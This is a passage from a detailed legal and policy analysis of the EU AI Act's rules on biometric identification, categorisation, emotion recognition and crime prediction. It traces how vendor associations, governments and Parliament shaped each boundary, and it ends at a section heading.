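The rules on judicial authorisation, impact assessments and listed crimes apply only to systems that fall under the ban. The police can avoid them by using a system that does not count as remote identification, by working from recordings, or by looking for suspicious behaviour without identifying anyone. The ban does not cover companies acting on their own behalf. Vendors sell products on both sides of these boundaries, and their associations tried to move or defend each one.

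### Identification and verification

The Commission's 2021 draft defined a remote identification system as one meant to identify people at a distance, whose user did not know in advance whether a particular person would be present. Eurosmart valued the second condition because it excluded what the industry calls facilitation, such as gates that recognise registered travellers and let them through without stopping. An airline knows which passengers to expect on a flight, but police scanning a street do not know who will walk past.

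In 2022 some MEPs wanted to change both features. Amendments 1054 and 1055 covered any system "capable of" identifying people, and these two and four others removed the point about advance knowledge. Eurosmart asked Parliament to reject all six, warning that ordinary phones would become high-risk systems. This warning was plausible. Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance will be debated until the final stages of AI Act*, citing Reuters, reports that some MEPs even wanted to ban people from unlocking devices with a face or fingerprint. Parliament left this ban out of its position.

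There was a serious argument for the words "capable of". Biometric Update's *Biometrics community breaks down details of AI Act proposals in EAB workshop* (2022) summarises a talk by a researcher at Delft University of Technology, who pointed out that biometric data collected for verification can also be used for identification, and that developers can adapt a verification system fairly easily. If the law defines a system only by its purpose, whether the system is covered depends on what the supplier says it is for.

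The negotiators kept the purpose test. The adopted text, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a remote identification system as one "for the purpose of identifying natural persons". A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the provider has some control over whether its product counts as high-risk. It has much less control over whether the ban applies, because the ban concerns what the police do. A force that pointed an office-door system at a crowd would be identifying people remotely, even if the provider had described a different use. Eurosmart got the wording it wanted, which was the Commission's own. By September 2023 it no longer complained about "capable of", which suggests that Parliament had already dropped the idea.

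Eurosmart preferred amendment 1059, which based the definition of remote biometric identification on whether people had consciously cooperated. It would have covered someone identified by a camera without their cooperation, but not someone who had registered, consented and then presented themselves at a gate. The adopted definition similarly covers identification of people "without their active involvement".

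EDRi, which wanted to ban every remote system in public places, also thought cooperation mattered. In January 2023 it defined remoteness by a combination of physical distance and whether people might be unaware of the scan. At the 2022 workshop, Pierre Gacon of the vendor IDEMIA presented a draft international standard for remote identification. The drafters had changed its title to refer to "passive capture subjects" because nobody was sure what "remote" meant. A Commission official responsible for AI policy spoke at the same event. The standard gave at least one vendor a say in the vocabulary, but lobbying is not needed to explain a test that both the industry and its strongest critics found sensible.

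Eurosmart had less success with its proposed definition of verification, which would have covered systems that worked "in close proximity" and only confirmed whether someone presenting themselves was permitted to enter. Article 3(36) still defines verification as one-to-one.

However, the recitals gave Eurosmart most of what it needed. Recital 17, on the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, also excludes systems that confirm a person's identity "for the sole purpose of having access to a service", unlocking a device or entering premises. The Commission reads this to include searches of a database. Its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a power plant where a camera compares whoever stands at the entrance with images of everyone allowed in, which is identification but not remote identification.

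The ban's reach depends on whether people actively take part, not on whether they consent, although Eurosmart's case in 2022 relied heavily on consent. Under recital 15, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, identification without the person's consent and identification with it are treated the same. The Commission adds that knowing about a camera is not enough, and that people have to step "actively and consciously" in front of one whose position encourages them to take part.

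Unlocking a phone is a clear case of verification. A shared family computer, which Eurosmart also mentions, may compare the face with several templates, but the person is still sitting in front of it and wants to log in.

An airport passport gate performs verification. A boarding gate that compares each face with those of all passengers on the flight performs identification, but it is not remote if travellers walk up to the camera to board. EDRi similarly does not consider a kiosk remote, because it scans only the person using it. It does regard as remote any ceiling cameras that flag people who have not registered, because they scan everyone in the building. The Commission treats the area where officers check passports as closed to the public, so the ban on police use does not apply there, but it does apply in the departure hall.

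Stadium entry is the hardest of the three, and the European Commission's guidance on it is not easy to reconcile. The February 2025 guidelines give a system that "screens all incoming visitors to a concert venue" as an example of real-time remote identification. But the Commission's *Biometrics* page, an undated collection of worked examples, says that a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for people on a blacklist does not count as remote, because visitors have to step in front of it to get in. The concert example is meant to illustrate timing, so the Commission may have had ceiling cameras in mind.

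The reasoning in the stadium example is weak. A banned supporter who walks up to the gate is trying to get past the camera, and has not claimed any identity for the system to confirm. Other fans take part only because they have no other way in. The same page excludes a "smart corridor" that films people from several angles as they walk through without stopping and compares them with a database of registered visitors. EDRi's ceiling cameras do nearly the same thing. The Commission counts the corridor's registered visitors as active participants, although the system must also scan unregistered visitors before staff or automatic doors can turn them away.

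These examples matter to vendors because a system that is not remote falls outside both the ban and the high-risk category for remote identification. The Security Industry Association had listed faster entry for registered fans among the products it wanted to protect, and Eurosmart had asked for the same protection in general terms. Both got it at least as much through the Commission's interpretation as through the wording of the Act. No evidence shows who suggested the examples.

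The stadium reasoning probably doesn't allow the police to look for a robbery suspect at the turnstiles without asking a judge. Recital 17 concerns systems whose sole purpose is access, and police looking for a suspect have another purpose.

### Police and private users

Unlike Parliament's version, the adopted ban covers only use "for the purpose of law enforcement", which means activities by law enforcement authorities "or on their behalf". Because the ban applies only to use, vendors may sell live identification systems to police forces, shops and stadiums, provided that the systems meet the high-risk requirements once these apply.

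The Security Industry Association and its partners had argued in a letter that a ban aimed at government surveillance should not affect "unrelated private sector applications". They mentioned casinos, venues, remote doormen and buildings that screen visitors against a short list of people, such as someone who has made a specific threat of violence or whom a court has ordered to stay away from an occupant. The associations added that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already imposed safeguards on such uses.

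This is true, but it does not help most of their examples. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. One exception is consent, which people must give freely. EDRi argues that consent cannot work for cameras in a public place, because anyone who needs to go in has to accept the scan. A casino may have the consent of a gambler who asked to be kept out, but to recognise him it has to scan every other visitor, who have not consented. A building that watches for one dangerous person has the same problem.

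A separate lane for registered fans is easier to justify, as long as other fans can use an ordinary entrance and the cameras do not scan them. Article 9 has other exceptions, such as when a national law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, so a screening system at a nuclear site might be lawful without anyone's consent. The associations' list included both products that could rely on consent and products that could not.

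Parliament's ban would have changed little for private users if data protection law is as strict as the associations implied, because they could not lawfully scan the public anyway. But if the law is loose enough to permit the products on the associations' list, it is a poor substitute for a ban. EDRi supports a clear ban because of problems with enforcement. It says that providers exploit the exceptions in the GDPR and that data protection authorities are "chasing after them", though its guide gives no number of cases.

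The Act leaves data protection law in place and adds duties for high-risk systems. These apply on private property as well as in public. The Council's paper from the final trilogue, which Henning published, also records a draft agreement under Article 14 that nobody should act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Under this rule, a casino could not turn away a customer based only on an unconfirmed match. Governments that considered this check disproportionate could exempt the police and border authorities from it.

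The line between police and private use is hard to draw when the two work together. Suppose a supermarket keeps photographs of people it has caught stealing, its cameras alert the guards when one returns, and the guards call the police. The Commission's guidelines say the ban does not cover banks acting on their own behalf against fraud or money laundering, and it would not cover the supermarket either. It does cover a transport company that provides security at the request of the police and under their instructions and supervision.

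An officer might mention to a store manager that a wanted man lives nearby, and the manager might add his picture to the store's watchlist. Under the guidelines, a company acts on behalf of the police only if they instruct it "on all major aspects" and supervise it. An informal hint would probably not meet this standard. The police would then benefit from a live search that they could not have run themselves without a national law and a judge's approval. The store would still have to justify the scan under the GDPR, and the police would have to justify how they used the result, but the ban would not apply.

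Other public bodies can also fall outside the ban. EDRi noted that the Commission's draft left local councils and university administrations free to identify people live, because they are not police. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reported that the law professor Douwe Korff repeated the criticism after negotiators agreed on the final text. The ban does cover a council or university if national law gives it policing powers and it uses live identification for that work.

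### Live and recorded footage

Parliament also wanted to ban identification from recorded footage. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) describes a single exception, for police prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation. The exception came from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament. According to Agence Europe, the committees voted down the group's amendment to permit such searches on 11 May 2023, and the group then obtained the court-authorised version as a compromise. It is one of the few changes in this area that an observer credits to a particular actor, in this case a political group.

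The Council wanted to treat the searches as high-risk and require users to tell the authorities that they had such a system. The adopted rules lie between the two positions.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Council paper, December 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Banned, except for serious crimes | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk |
| Private users | Banned | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk |
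| Authorisation | From a judge, before the search | None | From a court or a binding administrative authority, before the search or within 48 hours |
| First identification of a suspect | Authorisation needed | No authorisation | No authorisation |

Under paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. For example, if a camera films a burglar climbing through a window and nobody recognises him, the police can rely on that footage to compare his face with their database of photographs without authorisation.

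Once the search produces a name, the police want to know where the man went in the following week, so they run his face through recordings from the railway station. This is a targeted search for a suspect, so they must request authorisation from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. They can ask beforehand, or start at once and ask within 48 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop and delete the personal data connected with the search.

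In both situations, each search must be limited to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence, and nobody may suffer a legal disadvantage solely because of a match. Every search must be linked to a crime, a criminal case, a real threat of a crime or a particular missing person. The police must document every use in the case file and report to the supervisory authorities each year. Countries may pass stricter rules.

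The exception for first identification matches one of the associations' demands unusually well. In a letter of October 2023, they objected that Parliament's rule would hinder the search for "leads" at the start of an investigation, before the police had the information they needed to ask for authorisation. Parliament's text had no such exception and the final law does, so the timing is consistent with the associations having influenced the change. But governments were asking for no authorisation requirement at all, and any detective could have made the same point to an interior ministry. No one present at the negotiations is known to have credited the associations. The negotiators probably exempted the most common kind of search to get the governments to accept authorisation for the rest.

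The law also turned out looser than the first reports of the deal suggested. In December 2023 Henning wrote, based on those reports, that police could search recordings for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The adopted paragraph refers only to "a criminal offence", with no list of offences and no minimum sentence. An article in the magazine of the online retailer Galaxus, which relays reporting by netzpolitik.org, quotes the MEP Svenja Hahn's criticism that police could now use face recognition even for minor offences. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi added that the offences might include some that exist only in certain countries, such as abortion in Poland.

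In Hungary, for example, the police could search recordings for people who had attended a banned Pride march. Whether Article 26 allows such a search would depend largely on whether attending the march, a petty offence, counts as "criminal". If it does, the police could argue that everyone in the footage was a suspect, in which case the rule against untargeted searches would not protect any of them.

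Hahn's other complaint was that "retrospective" could mean a delay of only a few minutes. The Commission's guidelines partly answer this by treating a delay as generally significant at least when the person is likely to have left the place where they were filmed. At a football match, footage from half an hour ago would still count as live, since the spectators are in their seats. In a metro station, where passengers leave within minutes, footage of the same age would probably count as retrospective. A police force with a good network of cameras could then follow someone from station to station a few minutes behind, though a court might well decide that the delay was added to avoid the ban.

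The Commission says that an officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately submits the picture to a database may be breaking the ban, depending on the circumstances.

### Do quick searches need to be free of judges?

Eurosmart's main argument against prior authorisation was the "golden hour", a principle of British policing. It cited guidance from the police inspectorate and the College of Policing that investigators should secure and examine evidence as early as possible. Systems can overwrite footage, and a suspect can leave the country.

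Eurosmart is right that police need to be able to start quickly, but the 48-hour rule allows this, and the need for speed is no reason to leave a search unchecked afterwards. Eurosmart was commenting on Parliament's text, and it had a point there because that text required a judge's approval first. However, it asked for the whole provision to be deleted, when an urgent procedure like the one in the Commission's proposal for live identification would have solved the problem.

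It also objected that Parliament had limited the searches to serious crimes "as defined in Article 83(1)" of the EU's treaty, a concept it considered undefined. That article names areas of crime, such as terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime, but not individual offences, so countries could have drawn the limits differently. The final law has no such limit, which avoids this problem but also gives less protection.

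The only figure the associations gave for the benefits of face searches was that INTERPOL had identified about 1,500 people with its facial recognition system, which IDEMIA supplied, including criminals, terrorists, fugitives and missing persons. Eurosmart and the American association both cited this figure in autumn 2023, counting from the system's launch in late 2016. Eurosmart had also cited it in November 2022, but said then that the identifications had taken place "by the end of 2016", which cannot be right if the system had only just started.

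If the total is accurate, 1,500 identifications in nearly seven years is about 220 a year, or roughly one a year for each of INTERPOL's more than 190 member countries. The 2022 paper and the 2023 papers give the same total, so it may have been out of date and the real rate may have been higher. The total also doesn't show how many searches INTERPOL ran, how many matches were wrong or how many of the people the police would have found anyway. Some of these cases were surely important, and finding a single terrorist in time could justify many searches.

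But the number doesn't support Eurosmart's demand, because under Parliament's text the police could still have searched recordings for suspects in serious crimes if a judge agreed. The demand would need a count of the identifications that would have failed because of the wait for a judge.

In the 2022 paper, Eurosmart also defended live identification in public places by writing that biometric identification had produced 138,000 matches in France and helped to solve old cases. Its footnote cites the Wikipedia article on France's national DNA database. Matches to crime-scene DNA don't show how useful it is to scan the faces of a crowd.

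The strongest objection to the lighter treatment of recordings is that they reveal at least as much as live footage. EDRi sees no important difference between the two for human rights and considers recordings worse in some cases. A live camera can show that a journalist is meeting someone now, while an archive can show everyone the journalist has met over several months. The same goes for visits to a clinic or a gay bar. People who fear such searches may stay at home whether the police look today or next week.

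Defenders of the distinction between live and retrospective identification can point to the risk of error. The Commission's guidelines explain that live identification is riskier partly because its effects are immediate and there is little opportunity to check or correct a match. Police with a recording can compare the face with other evidence before they act. This is a good reason to be stricter about live systems where the danger is a wrongful arrest, but it does not address EDRi's concern, which would remain even if the software never made a mistake.

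Recital 95, on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 95* page, partly addresses the archive problem. Under the recital, police should limit a search to particular people, places and periods, and should use a closed set of legally obtained footage. Article 26 omits this detail, but a court could use the recital to decide what is "strictly necessary".

The 48-hour rule and the prohibition on untargeted searches do not apply for another year. Both are in Article 26, which is among the high-risk rules that the July 2026 amendment delayed, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Until then, police who search recordings have to follow the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement and their national law. The live ban already applies, so the delay makes the boundary between live and recorded footage more important than the legislators intended.

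### Identifying people and detecting behaviour

Much of what vendors sell as video analytics does not identify anyone. The software may count people on a platform, raise an alarm when someone enters a closed area or, in an example from the October 2023 letter, detect that someone has slipped and needs help. For such software, the associations worried less about the ban on live identification than about Parliament's other bans. They said Parliament's definitions of categorisation and emotion recognition covered "non-personal data and behavioural information" that had little to do with biometrics.

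They had some reason to think so. MEPs had introduced a category called "biometrics-based data", which Biometric Update's account of the 2022 workshop attributes to disagreement over what the word "biometrics" should cover. The adopted Article 3 does not contain that category, and its definitions of identification, categorisation and emotion recognition all refer simply to biometric data. The change matches the associations' complaint, but governments also wanted narrower bans, and there is no testimony about who had the category removed.

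The test for live identification is fairly clear. A system must compare a person's biometric data with those in a reference database, which the Commission considers indispensable. A camera that detects a fall does not meet this test, because it has no database and does not identify the person who fell. In its worked examples, the Commission also excludes thermal cameras that count train passengers and systems that warn drivers about people on the tracks.

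The difficult cases involve software that recognises the same person again without knowing the name. The Commission's guidelines give the example of police who follow a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by the colour of his clothes and the outline of his body. This is outside the rules on remote identification, provided that the software does not extract or match biometric features. But recital 15 lists body shape, gait and posture among the features that can identify people, and the guidelines say that following a person can itself be a form of biometric identification. A tracker that relied on a red jacket would be outside the rules. If the suspect took the jacket off and the software found him again by his build and his walk, the rules would apply, although the officer at the screen might not notice any difference.

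The Commission is more lenient about crime scenes. Police may collect all the footage connected with a crime and have software group each person's appearances, possibly by face. The system does not count as high-risk because the police only compare the recordings with one another and do not yet establish who anyone is. They can thus see what an unnamed person did near the scene, and can then find the name with one search of a police database. That search would normally be the first identification of a suspect, which needs no authorisation either.

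Detecting aggression is another borderline case. A system that measures the noise level in a stadium assesses the crowd as a whole. The Commission treats a system that looks for angry faces or threatening postures as emotion recognition, which is banned only at work and in education and is otherwise high-risk. Two products that do the same job can therefore fall into different legal categories, depending on which input the vendor chose.

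France passed a law on this kind of software before the AI Act was finished. Article 10 of its law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed an experiment at large events that faced serious security risks. Software could analyse camera footage for predefined events, such as an abandoned object, a crowd surge or a person in a closed area. The law prohibited face recognition and any use of biometric data, so France had drawn much the same line as the EU later would. The software was therefore outside the EU's ban on live identification, and France needed no exception to use it.

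The experiment ended on 31 March 2025. The committee that evaluated it reported uneven results, depending on the type of event, the place and the position of the cameras. The French parliament voted to extend it to 2027 anyway, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it was too loosely connected to the transport security law to which legislators had attached it. The objection was procedural, so the government could try again, and it included an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

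## Inferring traits, emotions and future crimes

Three more bans in Article 5 cover guesses about people's race, religion or politics, their emotions, and whether they will commit a crime. The Commission's 2021 draft contained none of them. Parliament added all three in June 2023, and the Council offered narrower versions at the last trilogue that December.

In the table, Parliament's column follows the list that its committees approved in May 2023, as TechYes summarised it. The Council's column comes from the trilogue paper in Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, the German version of his article. The adopted wording is quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

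| | Parliament, 2023 | Council paper, December 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric categorisation | Banned for sensitive characteristics such as gender, race, ethnicity, citizenship status, religion and political orientation | Banned for race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs and sexuality, unless the trait is directly linked to a specific crime or threat | Banned for the same traits as in the Council paper, without the exception for linked crimes but with an exemption for labelling datasets and for some police work |
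| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | As in the Council paper |
| Crime prediction | Banned if based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour | Banned only as the sole ground for putting someone under criminal investigation, without reasonable suspicion or human assessment | Banned if a person's risk of offending is assessed solely from profiling or personality traits |

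The Council's versions applied only to the people who use such systems. After a late change, the adopted versions also forbid companies to sell them. A company may not sell software for reading employees' moods, though it may sell live identification systems to the police.

### Race, religion and political opinion

A biometric categorisation system uses people's biometric data to assign them to groups, often without identifying them. For example, an advertising display might choose adverts based on the viewer's age or gender. The Act's definition excludes features that are inseparable from another commercial service, such as a filter that lets online shoppers see a product on their own face.

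Governments at first wanted light rules for biometric categorisation. In July 2022 the Czech presidency circulated a compromise that took it off the high-risk list, according to Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act*. Parliament instead proposed a ban, with an exception that required the person's prior consent. AlgorithmWatch's *Final EU negotiations on AI Act* includes campaigners' demand for a broader ban on all biometric categorisation in publicly accessible places.

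In a note to the Council on 24 November 2023, France asked to keep the possibility of police searching for people who express a religious belief or political opinion, for example by "the wearing of a badge or accessory", when those people were involved in violent extremism or presented a terrorist risk. Maggiore and colleagues obtained the note.

Two weeks later the Council's paper contained an exception for traits with "a direct link with a specific crime or threat". A recital was to mention religiously and politically motivated crimes. The exception is a more general version of France's request, and the timing is consistent with a French origin, although other governments may have asked for the same thing. Negotiators dropped the exception in the trilogue.

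The European Commission excludes sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, from the AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation, because these are not biometric data. Police may therefore use software to search their footage for everyone wearing a particular badge without breaking this ban. If they then identify the wearers by their faces, the rules on remote biometric identification apply.

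#### One sentence, two readings

The adopted ban replaces the Council's exception with a final sentence whose meaning is disputed. That sentence exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of photographs, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

On a narrow reading, the whole sentence is about sorting lawfully acquired datasets, for police work among other purposes. On a broad reading, it contains two separate exemptions, so police may categorise people by any trait, including race and religion.

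Suppose that police have lawfully seized thousands of photographs of a riot. Under both the narrow and the broad reading, they may use software to pick out everyone with red hair, since hair colour is not on the list of banned traits. Using it to pick out everyone it classifies as Muslim from their face is illegal under the narrow reading but falls outside the ban under the broad one.

Statewatch favours the broad reading because the Spanish version of the Act uses *ni* ("nor") where the English has "or". In the Spanish text, the ban covers neither the labelling of datasets nor categorisation by the police. Maggiore and colleagues also assume that the police are free to use such systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, disagrees. Statewatch quotes its warning that the sentence "should not be interpreted as a general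 derogation" and only clarifies that other kinds of categorisation can be legitimate.

The Spanish wording carries weight but can't settle the matter, because all official language versions of an EU law have equal force. Where they differ, the EU's Court of Justice looks at the purpose of the rule. Recital 30 supports the narrow reading. In it, lawmakers describe sorting lawfully acquired datasets, for example by hair or eye colour, and add that this can be useful in law enforcement.

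Ireland's opt-out also suggests that the ban on biometric categorisation binds the police. According to Statewatch, Ireland has opted out of certain provisions on police and judicial cooperation, including this ban. It would have had little reason to do so if the ban did not bind the police.

In its guidelines, the Commission comes close to the narrow reading, though it does not discuss the Spanish text. It says the exemption covers the labelling or filtering of datasets, "including for law enforcement purposes". For example, police may filter a collection of suspected child abuse images by the victims' age, gender, hair colour or scars, and by distinctive marks on the abusers' hands. A court would probably agree with the Commission. Until one rules, a police force can still argue for the broad reading, but the EU's data protection law for the police separately prohibits profiling that leads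 to discrimination by race, religion or similar traits.

#### Age checks, deepfakes and tests for bias

In their October 2023 letter, the Security Industry Association and its partners said they supported a ban on categorising people for discriminatory purposes. They feared that Parliament's version would also outlaw software that estimates children's ages online, detects deepfakes or checks other AI systems for bias.

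The adopted list of traits does not include age, so age checks are outside the ban. The fear that they would be covered was reasonable, because EU law prohibits discrimination by age and Verdict reported that Parliament's ban would cover "protected and sensitive characteristics". Deepfake detection is also outside the ban, since the software checks whether an image is genuine and does not assign anyone to a group.

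A developer testing whether a system works equally well for all ethnic groups may need faces labelled by ethnicity, and the exemption for labelling allows this. The Commission's example is a recruitment algorithm that would otherwise give members of one ethnic group a lower chance of a job interview.

The exemption was not in the Council's paper, so negotiators added it at the trilogue or in the drafting that followed, at least seven weeks after the letter. The associations may have helped prompt it. But recital 30 mentions police work and not bias, which suggests the negotiators were mainly thinking of investigators. Biometric Update reported that DigitalEurope had asked for "a more nuanced delineation of the ban's scope". Almost any compromise, including the final ban, would fit that description.

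The adopted list also leaves out gender and citizenship status, which were both on Parliament's list. According to CEPS, respondents to the Commission's consultation in late 2024 gave dialect recognition in asylum cases as an example of banned categorisation. But nationality is not a banned trait, and Statewatch reports that the EU's asylum agency is developing a tool to help identify applicants' nationality from the way they speak. Such a tool is probably legal, whereas the Commission considers a system that claims to deduce race from a voice to be banned.

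Some of the Commission's distinctions will be hard to maintain. For example, it says that a system that sorts people by skin colour is not banned, but one that infers race is. A shop or police force could easily use skin colour as a substitute for race. The Commission's test is whether the system has the objective of inferring a listed trait, so enforcement will depend largely on whether an authority can show what the vendor or user intended.

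### Emotions at work, at school and at the border

The Council's paper removed policing and border management from Parliament's ban on emotion recognition. The final wording is almost identical to the Council's, except that it also covers sales.

Maggiore and colleagues report that at the ambassadors' meeting on 29 November 2023, a week before the trilogue, Denmark asked for a ban limited to cases with a risk of discrimination, while the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia were "generally critical" of extending the bans to law enforcement. EuroMed Rights' *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), dated 8 December, accused governments of trying to preserve AI "lie-detectors" for policing and migration.

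The associations' letter dealt with the workplace and did not defend lie detectors. Its two examples were cameras that detect drowsy drivers and voice analytics that detect shouting in an emergency. Three cases help to show that neither needs the exception for "medical or safety reasons".

#### A drowsy driver

A haulage company fits its lorries with cameras that measure how often a driver's eyes close and sound an alarm. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition. The cameras are therefore outside both the ban and the high-risk rules for emotion recognition.

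If the vendor added a feature that detects anger, the system would infer an emotion in a workplace, because a lorry counts as one. The company would then need the safety exception, which the European Commission interprets narrowly as protecting life and health, not property. It would have to show that the monitoring was strictly necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, and it could not use the results to judge the driver's work.

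Recital 18 gives the fatigue of "professional pilots or drivers" as its example, which is similar to the one the trade associations used in autumn 2023. The recital is closer to their arguments than the exception in the article is. Nobody is known to have said who proposed the sentence, and a transport ministry could have thought of the same example.

The recital also covers the associations' other case. A raised voice is a "readily apparent" expression, so software that merely detects one is not emotion recognition unless it is used to infer that the speaker is angry.

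#### A call centre

The AI Act bans a company from analysing its employees' voices for anger on its telephone lines, even to prevent conflicts in a team. The company may analyse customers' voices, for instance to warn staff that a caller is losing patience, though the system would be high-risk. Maggiore and colleagues had expected the ban to protect customers in shops as well, but the Commission's guidelines, published two weeks after their article, excluded customers.

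Employees' voices are on the same calls, so the company has to keep the software from analysing them. The Commission allows its use on employees only for training, provided that the results do not reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job.

The Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, and the Commission does not count written text as biometric. So the company could probably avoid the ban, perhaps without employees noticing any difference, by transcribing their calls and having software judge their mood from the words alone. Other rules on monitoring workers could still apply.

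The guidelines are unfavourable to vendors of wellbeing products. The Commission says that systems to detect burnout or depression at work do not fall under the medical exception, and that employers may measure stress only where it creates a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery. It also applies the ban to job applicants, which Maggiore and colleagues had described as an unclear point. This affects products such as HireVue, which respondents to the consultation described as analysing candidates' emotions in video interviews.

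#### A border interview

A camera at a border post could look for signs of lying while a traveller answers questions. The EU has tried something similar in a project called iBorderCTRL. Parliament's text would have banned such a system. The adopted ban does not apply because the border post is not the traveller's workplace, though some respondents to the consultation named iBorderCTRL as a system that met every condition of the ban. Such a system is high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

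The weakest point in the design of the ban on emotion recognition is that it covers only work and education. Lawmakers explain in recital 44 that they chose these settings because of the imbalance of power there. The EDPS, quoted by Statewatch, replied that this reason "is even more applicable" to law enforcement and also applies to borders and asylum. An asylum seeker who refuses the interview may lose the case, while an employee who objects to monitoring can complain to a union or look for another job.

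If the software worked, a government could fairly argue that border guards have to judge travellers' honesty anyway, and that the safeguards for high-risk systems are enough.

#### Does emotion recognition work?

In recital 44, lawmakers express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of AI systems that infer emotions, including their limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. In its guidelines, the Commission cites *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of whether facial movements reveal emotions, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues.

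Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 callers are angry and that the software detects raised voices perfectly. Six of the angry callers raise their voices and four go quiet, so a raised voice is not a reliable sign of anger. Of the other 90 callers, 18 also speak loudly because of a bad line or a noisy street, so a raised voice is not specific to anger. The software produces 24 alerts, of which six are right. The result would be worse in a country where people normally speak more loudly, which is the problem of generalisability.

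Better measurement would not help here, since the software already detects every raised voice. The rapid progress of AI since 2019 therefore does not by itself answer the criticism. A system that also took account of the words and the situation might well do better, but experiments on real calls or interviews would be needed to show how much. Respondents to the consultation said that systems misread people from other cultures and that HireVue disproportionately screened out candidates with disabilities, but these submissions are weaker evidence than tests.

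These doubts have also been used to argue against a ban. Emilio Mordini, a psychiatrist who reviews projects for the Commission, told an industry seminar in February 2023 that MEPs' worries were probably excessive because AI could not read individuals and never would. Biometric Update's *EAB seminar plays down EU parliament's biometrics ethics concerns* reports that he advised MEPs to pay more attention to categorisation. His forecast was bold, and his conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a lie detector that doesn't work can still get an honest traveller refused entry if the officer believes it.

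Emotion recognition systems are unfair to the people they misjudge, and when they work they reveal feelings that people may have good reason to keep private. Both objections are at least as strong at a border as in an office. It is therefore hard to explain by science or the imbalance of power why the ban excludes policing and borders, and the most likely reason is the governments' requests of 29 November.

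### Who will commit a crime

Police use two main kinds of crime prediction. One estimates where crimes are likely, for instance to decide which streets to patrol, and the other estimates whether a particular person will offend. Parliament's ban mentioned location as well as profiling and past behaviour.

In October 2023 Spain's ambassador told his colleagues that predictive policing was "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Spain already used it and, according to Maggiore and colleagues, was the only EU country besides the Netherlands to admit doing so. A month later Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also argued against a complete ban. As on live identification, Germany was closer to Parliament's position, though with reservations, Biometric Update reported.

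As holder of the Council presidency, Spain presented the December paper, which offered very little. Under its wording, a force would have broken the law only if it opened an investigation into someone solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion and without a meaningful human assessment. An investigation could have fallen outside the ban if an officer had seriously reviewed the prediction.

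The adopted ban is wider. It applies when a system assesses someone's risk of offending, whether or not an investigation follows, and a human review is not enough to avoid it. MEPs therefore gained something, while the governments avoided a complete ban by keeping location-based prediction out of it.

All of this can be explained without any demand from vendors. In their October 2023 letter, the associations objected to several of Parliament's bans but not to this one, while the police working group on AI had put it on its agenda in March 2023. Ireland gained a further advantage because its opt-out from police cooperation rules also covers the ban on individual risk assessments.

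#### What "solely" does

The adopted text bans risk assessments "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. Recital 42 gives examples of these characteristics, including nationality, place of residence, number of children and level of debt. The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment "is already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity.

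Suppose a detective is investigating a burglary. A neighbour saw a man climb out of the back window, and the detective has found stolen goods in his flat. She then runs a program that rates his risk of reoffending as high, based on his age, address and previous convictions. Article 5 allows this because she already has evidence connecting him with the burglary. The program is a high-risk system.

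Now suppose she starts with the program. It rates everyone in the town, and she investigates the fifty people with the highest scores. If the scores come only from profiling, this is banned, even if she later finds the stolen goods in one of the fifty flats. Statewatch describes the rule similarly, saying the police may not use such techniques on a large dataset to single people out but may use them on people already singled out.

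Maggiore and colleagues wrote that the systems are allowed as long as a human oversees them. That was true of the Council's paper, but the Act also requires a factual basis.

Vendors might try to avoid the ban by adding another type of data, so that the score no longer rests "solely" on profiling. The European Commission says that any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful", and that such cases need individual assessment. Adding the results of one old traffic check would hardly be enough.

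Previous convictions are a harder case because they are objective and verifiable, but a conviction for burglary ten years ago is not evidence that the person committed one last week. The Commission's examples are permissive on this point. A judge deciding on pre-trial detention may use a tool that draws on the criminal history of people in similar cases and on age group, social behaviour, income and employment. Respondents to the consultation had criticised COMPAS, an American program for predicting reoffending, because they said such tools could perpetuate bias. A similar program could be legal in the EU if a judge or officer used it to support an assessment of established facts.

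The legal question is separate from whether the score helps the detective. The score estimates whether the man will commit a crime in future, which is weak evidence of whether he committed this one. If his score is high mainly because of convictions she already knows about, she would be counting them twice. A number from a computer may still make her more confident. The Act addresses this only through its duties for high-risk systems, which require that the people overseeing such a system be trained not to rely on it too much.

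#### Maps, tax returns and migrants

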